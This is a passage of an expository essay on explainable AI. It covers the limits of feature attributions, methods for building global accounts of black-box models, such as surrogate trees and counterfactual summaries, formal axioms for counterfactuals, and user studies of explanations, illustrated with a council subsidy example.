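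Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens for any sufficiently rich class of models, including ordinary neural networks. For any attribution value and any behaviour near Ben, some model in the class has both. If the attribution is used to test for a behaviour, the test's guaranteed rates of correct positive and correct negative answers add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

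This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of simple curves, with one coefficient drawn at random, the sign of the attribution did not match the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed if a feature raised or lowered the score, and if it affected the score at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but not on the three image datasets. The researchers suggest that models trained on tables can be quite simple, which is encouraging for a council whose data are also a table.

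*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each feature its own attribution fails even for some extremely simple functions when features are correlated. Attributions to groups of features can succeed in those cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a precise question and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, suppose the score can never change faster than the features do, and someone wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the score by 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect of a single feature with a probability above 90%, but testing ten features at once would require roughly 20,000 trials.

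### Adding up many explanations

Analysts average SHAP values over many cases to describe a whole model, but Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. Suppose the council published the decisions and counterfactuals of 10,000 refused applicants. A deep enough tree could match all 20,000 points and still either grant or refuse the next applicant. People cannot use these explanations to work out with certainty how the model treats anyone else unless they know something about its complexity.

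Overlapping anchors are the one exception. Suppose one anchor covers 100 people, 10 of whom are exceptions to it. A second anchor covers 20 of those 100 people, and 10 of the 20 are exceptions. The second anchor then covers all the exceptions to the first. The model must therefore refuse everyone covered by the first anchor but not the second, so together the two anchors amount to an anchor without exceptions.

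We can draw less than certain conclusions without any assumption about complexity. If the council's model refuses 300 randomly chosen non-pensioners with savings over 16,000, we can be 95% confident that it would grant the subsidy to fewer than 1% of such people. That conclusion comes from the 300 decisions, and explanations of them don't make it any stronger.

Estimates of this kind are harder to get for the explanations themselves. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who pools many people's decisions and explanations to check whether the explanations are true of the model. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule that should hold within some region around a case, which fits anchors, gradients and LIME. To check one, the auditor needs other cases in the same region, which can be very rare. If a region covers half the range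 of each of 20 independent and evenly spread features, only about one applicant in a million falls into it. The council probably wouldn't find a second one in 10,000 applications. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that when there are many features, auditors need more access to the model.

On the other hand, people can often copy a model quite well from its counterfactuals. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, trained surrogate models on a small neural network's decisions for 400 queries, with a counterfactual for each unfavourable decision. On four datasets, including income and credit data, the surrogates agreed with the network on 94% to 99% of test cases on average. Networks whose output changed less sharply with the input were easier to copy. The paper mainly compared its method with an older one that used the same counterfactuals,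 so it is unclear how closely a surrogate trained on decisions alone would have matched the network.

These results suggest that real models trained on tables are often far from the worst case. They do not contradict the theorems, because a surrogate that agrees with the model on 95% of cases may still be wrong about the neighbour. The number of features matters here too. Dissanayake and Dutta show that if the region of favourable decisions is convex (has no dents) and the counterfactuals are the closest ones, the expected error after *n* queries shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −2/(*d* − 1), where *d* is the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many queries with 5 features and about a thousand times as many with 21.

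Publishing a model's accuracy does not tell people how far they can generalise from one of its counterfactuals. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) studied models in which a pretrained network turns each input into a list of numbers and a separate classifier makes the decision from them. Replacing only the classifier changed the counterfactuals but left accuracy nearly the same.

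Günther and colleagues recommend adding information about the model's complexity or stability to the explanation. For example, a gradient becomes informative if the organisation also guarantees a distance within which it changes only gradually. Ben's council could similarly guarantee that every savings figure from 0 to 14,000 would have worked for someone with his income. That would answer the neighbour's question, but someone would have to check the whole range, and part of the appeal of counterfactuals was that nobody had to examine the model beyond a few altered cases. Methods that describe the whole model need even more computation.

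Günther and colleagues prove their theorems only for data in tables and leave text and language models to future work. They also regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Someone debugging a model may benefit from an uninformative explanation as a hint about where to look, since they can run the model again to check, which Ben's neighbour cannot do.

### How far a fired rule reaches

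If the council uses its four rules instead, Ben's explanation already covers other people. Schauer (1991) argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that a rule differs from a command because it applies to a class of events. Rule 4 excludes every non-pensioner with savings over 16,000, and Ben's justification structure shows that being excluded blocks the only route to a subsidy. Another non-pensioner with savings of 17,000 can therefore be certain of a refusal, however complicated the rest of the program is.

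An anchor with the same conditions and no exceptions would cover the same people. But with a black-box model, someone has to prove that there are no exceptions, while with the rules it follows from the way the program decides. Sufficient reasons also cover other cases, but they fix exact feature values. If the council records savings to the penny, a reason that includes savings of 18,000 covers only people with exactly that amount, and someone has to widen it into a range before it covers many others.

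When a rule fires, it establishes only its own conclusion. Under rule 2, everyone with an income of at most 20,000 has "low means", but Ben has low means and still gets no subsidy. Exceptions also limit which cases a rule applies to, so rule 4 never excludes a pensioner. Rule 4 does not exclude the neighbour, but this does not guarantee him a subsidy. He must also live in the area and have low means, and he can learn about these requirements only from the other rules.

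How well a rule predicts other decisions also depends on how strictly people follow it. Schauer contrasts decision-makers who follow a rule even where it serves its purpose badly with those who treat it as a rule of thumb. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults drive. The council's savings limit similarly excludes someone who needs all 18,000 to repair a roof. If caseworkers could waive the limit in such cases, the results might be fairer, but we could no longer infer from Ben's refusal that the next applicant with the same savings would be refused. A program that applies the rule without discretion makes decisions predictable, but it also applies the rule where it serves its purpose badly.

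People also need to be able to tell whether a rule covers them. Applicants cannot work out their own fraud scores, so when the council refuses one person under the fraud-score rule, the next applicant can't tell what to expect, even if the council adds SHAP values to the explanation.

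## Can a black-box model be given a global account after the fact?

The council's rules are a global explanation from the start. The owner of a black-box model has to construct one from the model's outputs. That explanation should state, for every possible case, which changes to the input would change the decision. This is easy for a very small model, but for larger models the available methods give approximations, which are wrong about some cases, leave some people out or contain too many rules for anyone to read.

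The subsidy shows what a complete account looks like. If the council records income and savings only as above or below their limits, each application consists of five yes-or-no answers, which makes 32 combinations. Someone who had never seen the rules could run the program on all 32 and find one formula that fits them:

```
grant  =  resident
          AND (low income OR disability benefit)
          AND (savings within limit OR pensioner)
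```

The program grants 9 combinations and refuses 23. Residence is the only condition that every grant shares, and no condition is common to every refusal. The formula also shows that changing one answer would reverse 15 of the 23 refusals, while the other eight, including Ana's, need at least two changes. Changing only the answer about residence would change the decision for 18 of the 32 combinations, compared with 6 for each of the other four answers.

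With 20 yes-or-no answers, this approach takes over a million runs, and with 40 it takes over a trillion. Beyond that point, people have to work from a sample of cases.

### Surrogate trees and rule lists

The most direct method is to record the black box's decisions on many cases and fit a surrogate tree to them. The tree's *fidelity* is the share of cases on which it agrees with the black box. *ReasonX* used a surrogate tree with at most three questions per case to imitate a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. The tree agreed with the model on 92.1% of cases set aside for testing. A deeper tree would have agreed more often, but its rules would have been longer. More generally, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) write in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* that global rule models are often either too simple to be accurate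 or too complex to read.

If the black box is an ensemble of decision trees, its trees can supply the rules. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) treats every path through the trees as a candidate rule and selects a set by criteria such as fidelity and *coverage*, the share of cases to which the rules apply. One selected rule predicts an income over $50,000 for people aged 28 to 60 who have capital gains above 7,055 and work at most 89 hours a week. The rule is short, but it doesn't cover people with smaller capital gains.

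A high average fidelity can hide errors about small groups. Suppose a surrogate for the council's program has one rule, which grants the subsidy to residents with a low income and savings within the limit and refuses everyone else. It agrees with the program on 27 of the 32 combinations. The other five all describe people who qualify only because of disability benefit or the exemption for pensioners. If these people make up 3% of applicants, the surrogate's fidelity is 97%, yet its rule leaves out both disability benefit and being a pensioner. Anyone who publishes a surrogate should therefore report its fidelity for separate groups as well as overall.

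High fidelity can also require a very long account, because trees and rule lists have no intermediate concepts such as "low means". Suppose a policy has ten requirements and two ways to meet each of them. A program with a name for each requirement needs 21 rules: one that lists the ten requirements and two for each of them. A decision tree that always agrees with it needs at least 1,024 paths ending in a grant, one for each combination of ways to qualify. Someone fitting a tree to the policy's decisions doesn't have the names that its writer had for the ten requirements.

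### Explaining each case and merging the results

Another approach is to fit a separate small tree around each case. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) describe one version, LORE, in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. LORE copies the case, then alters and recombines the copies over ten rounds, keeping those closest to the original. Half of the search is for neighbours with the same decision and half is for neighbours with the opposite one. LORE then fits a decision tree to about 1,000 of these artificial neighbours.

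The tree provides both kinds of explanation. In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The applicant's path through the tree gives the rule that the bank refuses clerks aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900. LORE then searches the paths that end in a loan being granted and keeps those with the fewest conditions that the applicant fails. In this case it keeps two, one requiring an income above 900 and the other a different kind of job.

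Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE's local trees with a single global tree. On German credit data, LORE's trees matched the black box's decision in 92.5% of the cases they were explaining, and the global tree matched it in 88.0%. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, the figures were 94.2% and 90.2%, and LORE's trees were less than half as deep. The paper also reports a much larger gap in fidelity on the German data, 0.99 against 0.57, but that comparison is less informative because it tests LORE on the artificial neighbours used to fit each tree and the global tree on the whole test set.

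Explaining a thousand applicants one by one would produce a thousand small trees, which together are no easier to grasp than the original model. Pedreschi and colleagues propose explaining every case in the training data and then repeatedly merging similar explanations. They assume that the boundary between the two decisions is simple near most cases, and that similar cases have similar explanations. They argue that a model with complicated boundaries around every case has probably fitted the noise in its training data. That is reasonable, but a good model can still be complicated in a few places, and those places may contain rare exceptions.

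Merging can also extend a rule to cases that nobody has checked. In one of their examples, a bank refuses credit if someone's credit balance is at most 200 and their checking balance is at most 300. It also refuses if the credit balance is at most 300 and the checking balance is at most 200. The merged rule sets the limits at *a* for the credit balance and 500 − *a* for the checking balance, for any *a* between 200 and 300. This covers a customer with 250 in each account, although neither original rule does. Someone has to run the model to find out whether it refuses that customer. As the theorems on single-case explanations showed, collecting more local explanations does not settle such cases if the model could be arbitrarily complex.

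Later tools automate the merging. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes one called GLocalX, which combines similar local explanations in stages. *CFIRE* (2025) builds rules from groups of features that local explanations often mark as important together. The paper also notes that different local methods explain the same prediction differently. A merged account therefore depends on the local method as well as on the model.

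### Summaries of what groups could change

A lender that wants to know whether its model treats two groups differently may not need an account of every decision. A summary of what refused people in each group would have to change could be enough. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, introduced AReS, which writes such summaries as rules within groups. For the subsidy, part of one might be:

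```
if not a pensioner:
    if savings over 16,000  →  savings at most 16,000
```

This rule covers both Ben and Ana, but its advice works only for Ben. AReS chooses a set of rules that scores well on how many refused people it covers, how often its advice works, and how difficult the changes are. In the experiments, a set could have at most 20 rules. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so AReS uses an approximate search.

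Experts compare features in pairs, judging for example whether it is harder to raise one's income or to open another bank account, and a statistical model turns their answers into difficulty scores. Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated these answers at random in their experiments, so the scores they report do not reflect real difficulty.

Following the summary's advice would have reversed 97% of unfavourable decisions by a neural network trained on bail data, but only 40% of those by a random forest trained on German credit data. For the random forest, the best method that advised people individually would have reversed just 31%. Accuracy levelled off at about 10 to 15 rules.

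Rawal and Lakkaraju also asked 21 people to look for racial bias in a model that required one group to change twice as many features as others. Of those who saw AReS summaries, 90% noticed the bias, compared with 20% of those who saw averages of individual advice. The biased model was itself a set of AReS-style rules, which favoured AReS. In a further study with 36 people, 89% of those who saw AReS summaries noticed the bias in a neural network, compared with 44% of the other group, but both groups reached 89% on a simple weighted-sum model.

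*Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) points out that AReS sorts numbers into ranges before it searches for rules. If one range for savings ran from 15,000 to 20,000, no AReS rule could set the cutoff at the council's limit of 16,000.

*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) handles numbers differently, by giving everyone in a group the same direction of change but letting the distance vary from person to person. Under the council's scoring model, 5 − 0.1 × income − 0.25 × savings, Ben needs savings 4,000 lower and Ana needs savings 7,600 lower. A single recommended reduction would be either too small for Ana or almost twice what Ben needs. With a shared direction, the summary is "lower savings", followed by the range of amounts. It still leaves out anyone with an income above 50,000, whom the model would refuse even with no savings.

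GLOBE-CE finds its direction by trying many at a fixed distance and choosing the one that changes the most decisions. It then computes how far each person must move in that direction for their decision to change. On four datasets and three types of model, it covered more people with smaller changes than earlier methods and was orders of magnitude faster. Some earlier methods took over three hours on fairly small datasets.

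Ley and colleagues argue that poor coverage or unnecessarily large changes can mislead an auditor. Suppose two groups need equally large changes to get a grant, but the search finds a larger change than necessary for one of them. The auditor would then see a bias that does not exist, and the same kind of error can also hide a real one. This is a strong reason to prefer methods that come close to the smallest change, even if the summary is only meant to compare groups.

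### T-CREx: where to aim, and for whom

Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, combine surrogate trees with group summaries in a tool called T-CREx. Its *counterfactual rules* describe groups of cases that usually get the desired decision, and its *metarules* state which rule is best for whom. The method has four main steps:

1. Fit a tree to the black box's decisions. Each branching point and each end point of the tree defines a region, such as "age 40 to 51 and at most 40 working hours". In the main experiments, every region had to contain at least 2% of the data.
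2. Keep the regions where at least 90% of cases get the desired decision, and drop any that lie inside a larger one. A stricter version requires 99%.
3. Use the limits of these regions to divide all possible cases into cells. Everyone in a cell has to change the same features to reach a given region, so the same region is best for all of them. The best region is the one that requires the fewest changed features, and ties go to the region with more people in it.
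4. Fit a second tree to merge cells that have the same best region. The merged cells are the metarules.

The whole account of a model that predicts high incomes consisted of two rules and five metarules. One metarule applies to an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week. The model would probably predict a high income for this person if they were married and had at least a bachelor's degree, as long as they stayed between 40 and 51 and worked no more than 40 hours. At 55, a different metarule would apply, and the person would also have to work at least 41 hours.

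Bewley and colleagues compared T-CREx with AReS, LORE and a third tool on nine datasets. The version of T-CREx that required 99% accuracy gave the most accurate rules on eight of them. The 90% version's rules covered the most cases on all nine and were the shortest on seven. Raising the required accuracy made the rules narrower and longer. Each version explained every test case in all nine datasets in less than five seconds. On one dataset, AReS took about 13 times as long to explain a single case on average.

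These results are good, but even a rule with 99% accuracy can have exceptions. T-CREx can also miss small groups, because each region must contain at least 2% of the data. If only 1% of the council's applicants were pensioners, the tree could not separate them from the rest, and their exemption would not appear in the account. Some of the advice is also impossible to follow, because T-CREx cannot exclude changes such as becoming younger. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of features, although this did not make T-CREx slow on the nine datasets.

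### Fitted rules do not make the decisions

Like anchors, the rules these methods produce describe a model's behaviour and are not the rules it executed. Suppose the council publishes a T-CREx rule, and the model refuses someone who satisfies it. Nothing has gone wrong in the model, because the rule allowed for exceptions. But if the council's rule-based program refused someone entitled to the subsidy under its four rules, the program would have a bug.

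Rules fitted to a black-box model are not necessarily the rules it used, even when they have perfect fidelity, because programs with different rules can make the same decisions. Rules taken from the trees of an ensemble are paths the model does follow, but no single path determines the outcome because the model combines the results of all its trees.

A council that trusts a surrogate enough to publish it could use the surrogate to make the decisions, so that the published rules are the ones applied. The council would lose any accuracy the black box had gained from its complexity, and should measure that loss before assuming that it needs the black box.

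### What would an exact global counterfactual be?

The methods so far allow exceptions. Amgoud and Cooper ask what kinds of counterfactual are possible without them, and which useful properties an explanation can have at the same time. They state nine properties as axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
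| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values that the case has |
| Coreness | It contains only values shared by every case with that decision |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing all the values in the explanation changes the decision, whatever the new values are |
| Novelty | The explanation contains only values that the case does not have |
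| Strong Validity | Every case with the values in the explanation gets a different decision |
| Weak Validity | Giving this case the values in the explanation changes its decision |

Their example is a program that decides where to take a friend, given the weather and the friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
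| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Combinations of the axioms define five types of counterfactual. *Necessary* reasons are values the case would have to lose, and *sufficient* reasons are values that would lead to a different decision. The table below applies the five types to a climber whom the program sends to the mountain on a mild day, and to Ben. It lists only the shortest reasons, separated by semicolons.

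| Type | Axioms | Climber on a mild day | Ben's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | none | none |
| Local necessary | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | mild; climbing | savings over the limit; not a pensioner |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | hot; reading | resident with low income and savings within the limit, and three others |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, Strong Validity | hot; reading | none |
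| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, Weak Validity | hot; freezing; reading; skiing | savings within the limit; pensioner |

Nearly all existing counterfactual methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues, produce credulous sufficient reasons, which are the easiest to satisfy because they only have to work for one case. For example, freezing weather changes the decision for the climber, but a skier still goes to the mountain on a freezing day.

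A global necessary reason must be shared by every case with the same decision. "Hot" is one for the beach, since the program never chooses the beach in other weather. The mountain has none, because the program chooses it for climbers on mild days and for skiers on freezing days, two kinds of case that share no feature. Residence is a global necessary reason for granting the subsidy, but no such reason exists for refusing it.

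Ana's case alone proves this. A value shared by all refusals would have to be part of every sufficient reason for a refusal. If a sufficient reason left it out, an applicant could change that value and still be refused. Ana's two sufficient reasons have no value in common. The same argument applies to any decision that a person can receive on two unrelated grounds, so global necessary reasons often do not exist.

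Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of axioms are impossible, and all seven include Success. A method can therefore avoid the conflicts if it is allowed to return nothing for some cases. The conflicts have a few simple causes:

- Success and Non-Triviality conflict with Coreness because some decisions have no shared values. They conflict with Equivalence and Feasibility together for the same reason, since an explanation made of each case's own values can be the same for all of them only if they share those values.
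- Success and Non-Triviality also conflict with Equivalence and Novelty together. For the subsidy, every possible answer occurs in some refusal, so no answer is new to all refused applicants.
- Success and Feasibility conflict with Sceptical Validity. For a reader on a freezing day, whom the program sends to the cinema, neither value is enough. The decision stays the same if the weather becomes mild, if the activity becomes climbing, or if they change to mild and skiing.
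- Success and Feasibility conflict with Weak Validity because giving a case values it already has cannot change anything. With Non-Triviality, they conflict with Novelty because no value can be both present and new.
- Success and Novelty conflict with Strong Validity, as in Ben's case, where a guaranteed grant depends on his already being a resident.

Global sufficient reasons always exist, so an exact global account can be built from them. The subsidy has seven minimal ones. Four guarantee a grant, each combining residence with one way to have low means and one way to avoid exclusion. The other three guarantee a refusal: living outside the area, having neither a low income nor disability benefit, and having high savings without being a pensioner. T-CREx rules resemble these reasons, but Strong Validity allows no exceptions. The drawback is that there can be many reasons. The policy with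 ten requirements would have 1,024 that guarantee a grant.

### Is it harder to explain all cases than one?

Whether explaining every case is harder than explaining one depends on the model and the question. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares the two for decision trees, weighted sums and neural networks with yes-or-no inputs.

One question is how few features are enough to settle the decision. For a single case, this means finding its shortest sufficient reason. For all cases, it means finding the smallest set of features whose values always settle the decision. For the subsidy, that set contains all five features. If the form also asked for the applicant's shoe size, it would not be in the set, because it doesn't affect the decision.

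Bassan and colleagues prove that a whole model has only one minimal set of this kind. Checking the features one at a time and dropping each one that is not needed therefore always leads to the same set, whatever the order. A single case can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, as the handwritten digits showed.

| Question | Decision tree: one case / all | Weighted sum: one case / all | Neural network: one case / all |
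|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest set of features that fixes the decision? | hard / easy | easy / hard | very hard / hard |
| Is a feature irrelevant? | hard / easy | hard / hard | very hard / hard |
| Can changing this feature alone always reverse the decision? | easy / easy | easy / easy | easy / hard |

"Easy" means that running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. "Hard" problems are at least NP-hard or coNP-hard, where coNP problems involve proving that no example exists. Researchers believe that "very hard" problems would remain difficult even for a computer that could solve the hard ones instantly. In the last row, "one case" is the question for a particular applicant, and "all" is the question of whether the answer is yes for every applicant.

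For a decision tree, one can test whether a set of features determines the decision by comparing pairs of paths that end in different decisions. If two such paths do not conflict on any feature in the set, the set does not determine the decision. Even a large tree has a manageable number of pairs.

The reverse is true of weighted sums, where each decision is easy to explain but the formula can be difficult to summarise for all applicants. For one applicant, each feature adds a known amount to the score, so one can start with the features that contribute most to the decision and stop when the others can no longer reverse it. For all applicants, one has to know whether any combination of values for the chosen features brings the score so close to the threshold that the remaining features could change the decision. That amounts to asking whether some of a list of numbers add up to a total within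 a narrow range, which is a classic hard problem.

For neural networks, the global set is hard to find, but easier to find than the shortest reason for one case. Bassan and colleagues note that a program could find the global set with one call per feature to a verification tool, which proves statements about all of a network's inputs. Each call may still take too long for a large network.

These are worst-case results, and the easier global question is modest. Its answer lists the features that matter to at least one person's decision, but not which changes would alter whose decision. Amgoud and Cooper's results cover more of that question and are less encouraging, because finding a global necessary or sufficient reason is NP-hard even if the model is a logical formula that everyone can read.

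### Global questions about rule programs

The same difficulty therefore affects rule-based systems. Anyone can read the council's four rules and work out the formula, but the heart failure program encodes almost 80 pages of guidance. A doctor can check each of its rules and still be unable to predict what changing one would do, because exceptions elsewhere may cancel the effect. Similarly, Rawal and Lakkaraju argue that although a person can technically read a decision tree with a hundred levels, nobody would call it interpretable.

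One clear advantage of rule programs is that a solver can test exactly whether a specific claim holds in all cases. Suppose the council lets the five answers vary freely, so its program has 32 answer sets, one for each combination. To check that nobody outside the area can get the subsidy, the council adds a requirement that the applicant be a non-resident who gets it. No answer set remains, which proves the claim. If the claim were false, the solver would return a counterexample.

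Eiter and colleagues describe several tools that explain why a program has no answer sets. Some find a minimal group of rules that cannot all hold, and others remove irrelevant detail. In an extended version of the donkey example, the manager keeps the ban on musicians over 21 but also requires every donkey that can sing to be a musician. The 25-year-old donkey can sing, so the rules allow no outcome. Leaving out the statements about old age and selling makes the contradiction easy to see.

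Other questions about whole programs are harder to answer with existing tools:

- *Why is this outcome the best one?* Some programs assign penalties to outcomes and choose the one with the lowest total. No tool explains that choice directly. A user has to add the requirement that the total be lower still, then ask why no outcome meets it. Of the eight tools whose language support the survey compares, only one, a debugger, accepts the rules that assign penalties.
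- *Why does a statement hold in these outcomes?* If the council asked why the subsidy is missing from 23 of its 32 answer sets, current tools would give 23 separate explanations. They could not produce the three general grounds for refusal.
- *Why are there so many outcomes, or so few?* No existing method explains why only 9 of the 32 combinations lead to a grant.

A correct explanation can also be too detailed to help. Eiter and colleagues give the example of colouring a map-like network so that no two connected points have the same colour. A solver may need a long proof to show that three colours are not enough, when the reason is that four of the points are all connected to each other. An expert would understand that reason immediately, but no one yet knows how to derive such explanations automatically.

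## Which kind of explanation do people understand and use better?

Experiments have not found either kind of explanation to be better overall. People tend to prefer a counterfactual when they want to change an outcome, but a plain statement of the reason can be easier to read. People have not reliably learned from either kind to predict what a system will decide next. Several of the experiments also used simplified or approximate rules instead of the rules a program executes, so those experiments are weak evidence about justification structures.

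### What the studies measure

Suppose the council sent some applicants explanations by rules and others counterfactuals, and wanted to know which worked better. It could measure several things:

- *Predicting the output.* Can Ben tell whether his neighbour will get the subsidy?
- *Predicting the effect of a change.* Can he tell whether spending 1,000 of his savings would be enough?
- *Quality of a person's own decision.* Does a caseworker who sees the program's advice and its explanation decide better?
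- *Felt understanding.* Does Ben believe that he understands the refusal?
- *Preference.* Which explanation would he rather receive?
- *Trust.* Does he rate the program as trustworthy, or does a caseworker follow its advice more often?

Researchers can mark people's predictions and decisions as right or wrong. How well people think they understand and which explanation they prefer are matters of opinion. More trust is an improvement only if the program is trustworthy.

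A result on one measure often doesn't hold on another. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), people fed plants to a pack of imaginary aliens, and a hidden model determined whether the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, players saw which choices would have worked better. One group received the closest counterfactuals and the other received plausible ones, meaning cases from the model's training data. Among the 74 players whose data passed the quality checks, those with the closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two of the twelve rounds. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the explanations, or in how well they could name the plants that mattered. Plausible counterfactuals may do better in a familiar setting, where people already have a sense of what is plausible.

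### Experiments from 1995 to 2022

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, showed auditors a simulated expert system with three kinds of explanation: a trace of its rules, the reasons behind the rules, and its overall strategy. Explaining the reasons behind the rules increased the auditors' acceptance of its conclusions the most. This fits Swartout's objection to bare traces, although accepting a conclusion is different from understanding it.

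Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested over 200 people in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (2009). People who were told why a system had acted as it did understood it better and trusted it more. Those who were told why it had not acted differently understood it less well but performed adequately. According to Kuhl and colleagues, people in that study who received "what if" explanations did no better than people who received none. They suggest that the players in their own study learned from counterfactuals because the game gave them a goal and repeated feedback.

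van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, used an imaginary app that recommends a higher or lower insulin dose to someone with diabetes. Its rules had simple limits, such as a lower dose for anyone planning to drink more than one unit of alcohol. One group saw rules, another saw examples and a third saw no explanations. In the part of the study about understanding, participants worked through 18 cases and then predicted the app's advice in 30 new ones.

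According to the summary in *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), the rules helped people identify the deciding factor in a case and made them feel they understood the app. But neither rules nor examples improved their predictions, and people tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong.

Warren and colleagues then compared counterfactuals with causal explanations. Their 127 participants used an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. For example, the counterfactual group read that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4, the causal group read that he was over it because he drank 4 units, and a control group read only that he was over it. Each participant predicted 40 cases with feedback and 40 without.

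| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, but not significantly better than the causal group. It was also significantly more satisfied and trusting than the causal group. The gain in accuracy is small, given that random guessing would get about half the cases right.

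The causal explanations also gave unusually little information. "Because he drank 4 units" does not include the limit, while the counterfactual shows that John's limit is between 3 and 4 units. An explanation by rules would include the limit, so this result does not show that people would prefer counterfactuals to rules.

People found yes-or-no features easier than numbers, whichever explanation they saw. Their predictions improved from the first set of cases to the second when they focused on gender or on whether the drinker had a full stomach, but not when they focused on units, weight or drinking time. This evidence suggests that Ben may understand the exemption for pensioners more easily than the effect of a change in his savings.

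### Two explanations from the same smart home

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, come closer to comparing Ben's two explanations, because they generated both kinds from rules that a program executes. In a smart home, if-then rules control devices such as lamps and blinds. Each rule has a priority, and when several apply to the same device, the one with the highest priority takes effect.

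A person asks for an explanation when a device is not in the state they expected. The causal explanation gives the conditions of the rule that fired. To build the counterfactual, the method first gets the expected state from an existing tool. It then looks for *suitable* rules, which would bring about that state, and *disturbing* rules, whose conditions currently hold and which prevent it. There are three possible situations:

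| What happened | What the counterfactual describes |
|---|---|
| No suitable rule applied, and no disturbing rule did either | Changes that activate a suitable rule |
| A suitable rule applied, but a disturbing rule had higher priority | Changes that block the disturbing rule |
| A disturbing rule applied, and no suitable rule did | Changes that block the disturbing rule and activate a suitable one |

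A person can change a rule's condition directly, for example by opening a window, or another rule can change it. The method therefore works backwards through the rules to find the smallest set of changes. If a condition has to be false and another rule would immediately make it true again, the method has to block that rule too. It can also leave an interfering rule active and activate a suitable rule with higher priority.

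Several sets of changes may remain. If the user can carry out some of them, the method drops any that nobody can bring about, such as one that requires a change in the weather. It also drops sets of more than three changes. It ranks the rest by how few changes they need, how recently the home was in the suggested state, how few side effects they would have, and whether they undo something unusual.

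Trapp and colleagues give the example of Alice, who expects a lamp to be off in the evening but finds it on. Two rules turn it on, one after 5 p.m. (priority 4) and one after sunset (priority 2). Two others turn it off, one in sunny weather (priority 1) and one when the room is empty (priority 3). Alice cannot change the time or the weather, so the explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty.

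This is false under the rules as listed. If higher numbers take priority, the 5 p.m. rule beats the empty-room rule, and if lower numbers do, the sunset rule beats it, so the lamp stays on in both cases. The priorities may contain a mistake, but the example shows a danger in leaving out changes that nobody can make, because the remaining changes may not be enough. A program can catch this by running the rules on the altered case before it shows the explanation.

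The experiment consisted of 15-minute interviews with 17 people recruited through personal contacts. They saw six confusing scenes in a home or office and, for each one, ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. In one scene, the lights were at 70% brightness. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual was that the lights would have been at 100% if a device had been connected to the projector. The two explanations concern different rules, so someone who received only one would not learn what the other contains.

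Over all 102 rankings, causal explanations came first slightly more often than counterfactuals, but they also came last more often. Preferences depended on the situation and the person:

- People preferred causal explanations under time pressure. So did those who had said beforehand that they liked longer explanations or wanted reasons.
- People preferred counterfactuals when they strongly wanted an explanation, wished to change the situation and could act on the suggestion. So did those who had said they liked short explanations or wanted solutions.
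- Among counterfactuals, they slightly preferred those that blocked a disturbing rule to those that activated a suitable one.

Participants rated the language of causal explanations much higher than that of counterfactuals, at 4.24 on average against 2.94. They rated the content of counterfactuals slightly higher, at 3.65 against 3.53. Some of the difference in language may come from the template that produced the counterfactuals. In one of them, the blinds would be fully down if the plant lights "were not off".

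Trapp and colleagues report no significance tests, and with 17 people only large differences would be detectable. In a simple choice between two explanations, at least 13 of the 17 would have to prefer the same one to pass the usual 5% test. The scenes in which people preferred causal explanations also came first, so people may have come to like counterfactuals more as they got used to them. The study measured only opinions and didn't test whether people could predict what the home would do or work out how to change it.

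### Advice on loans and house prices

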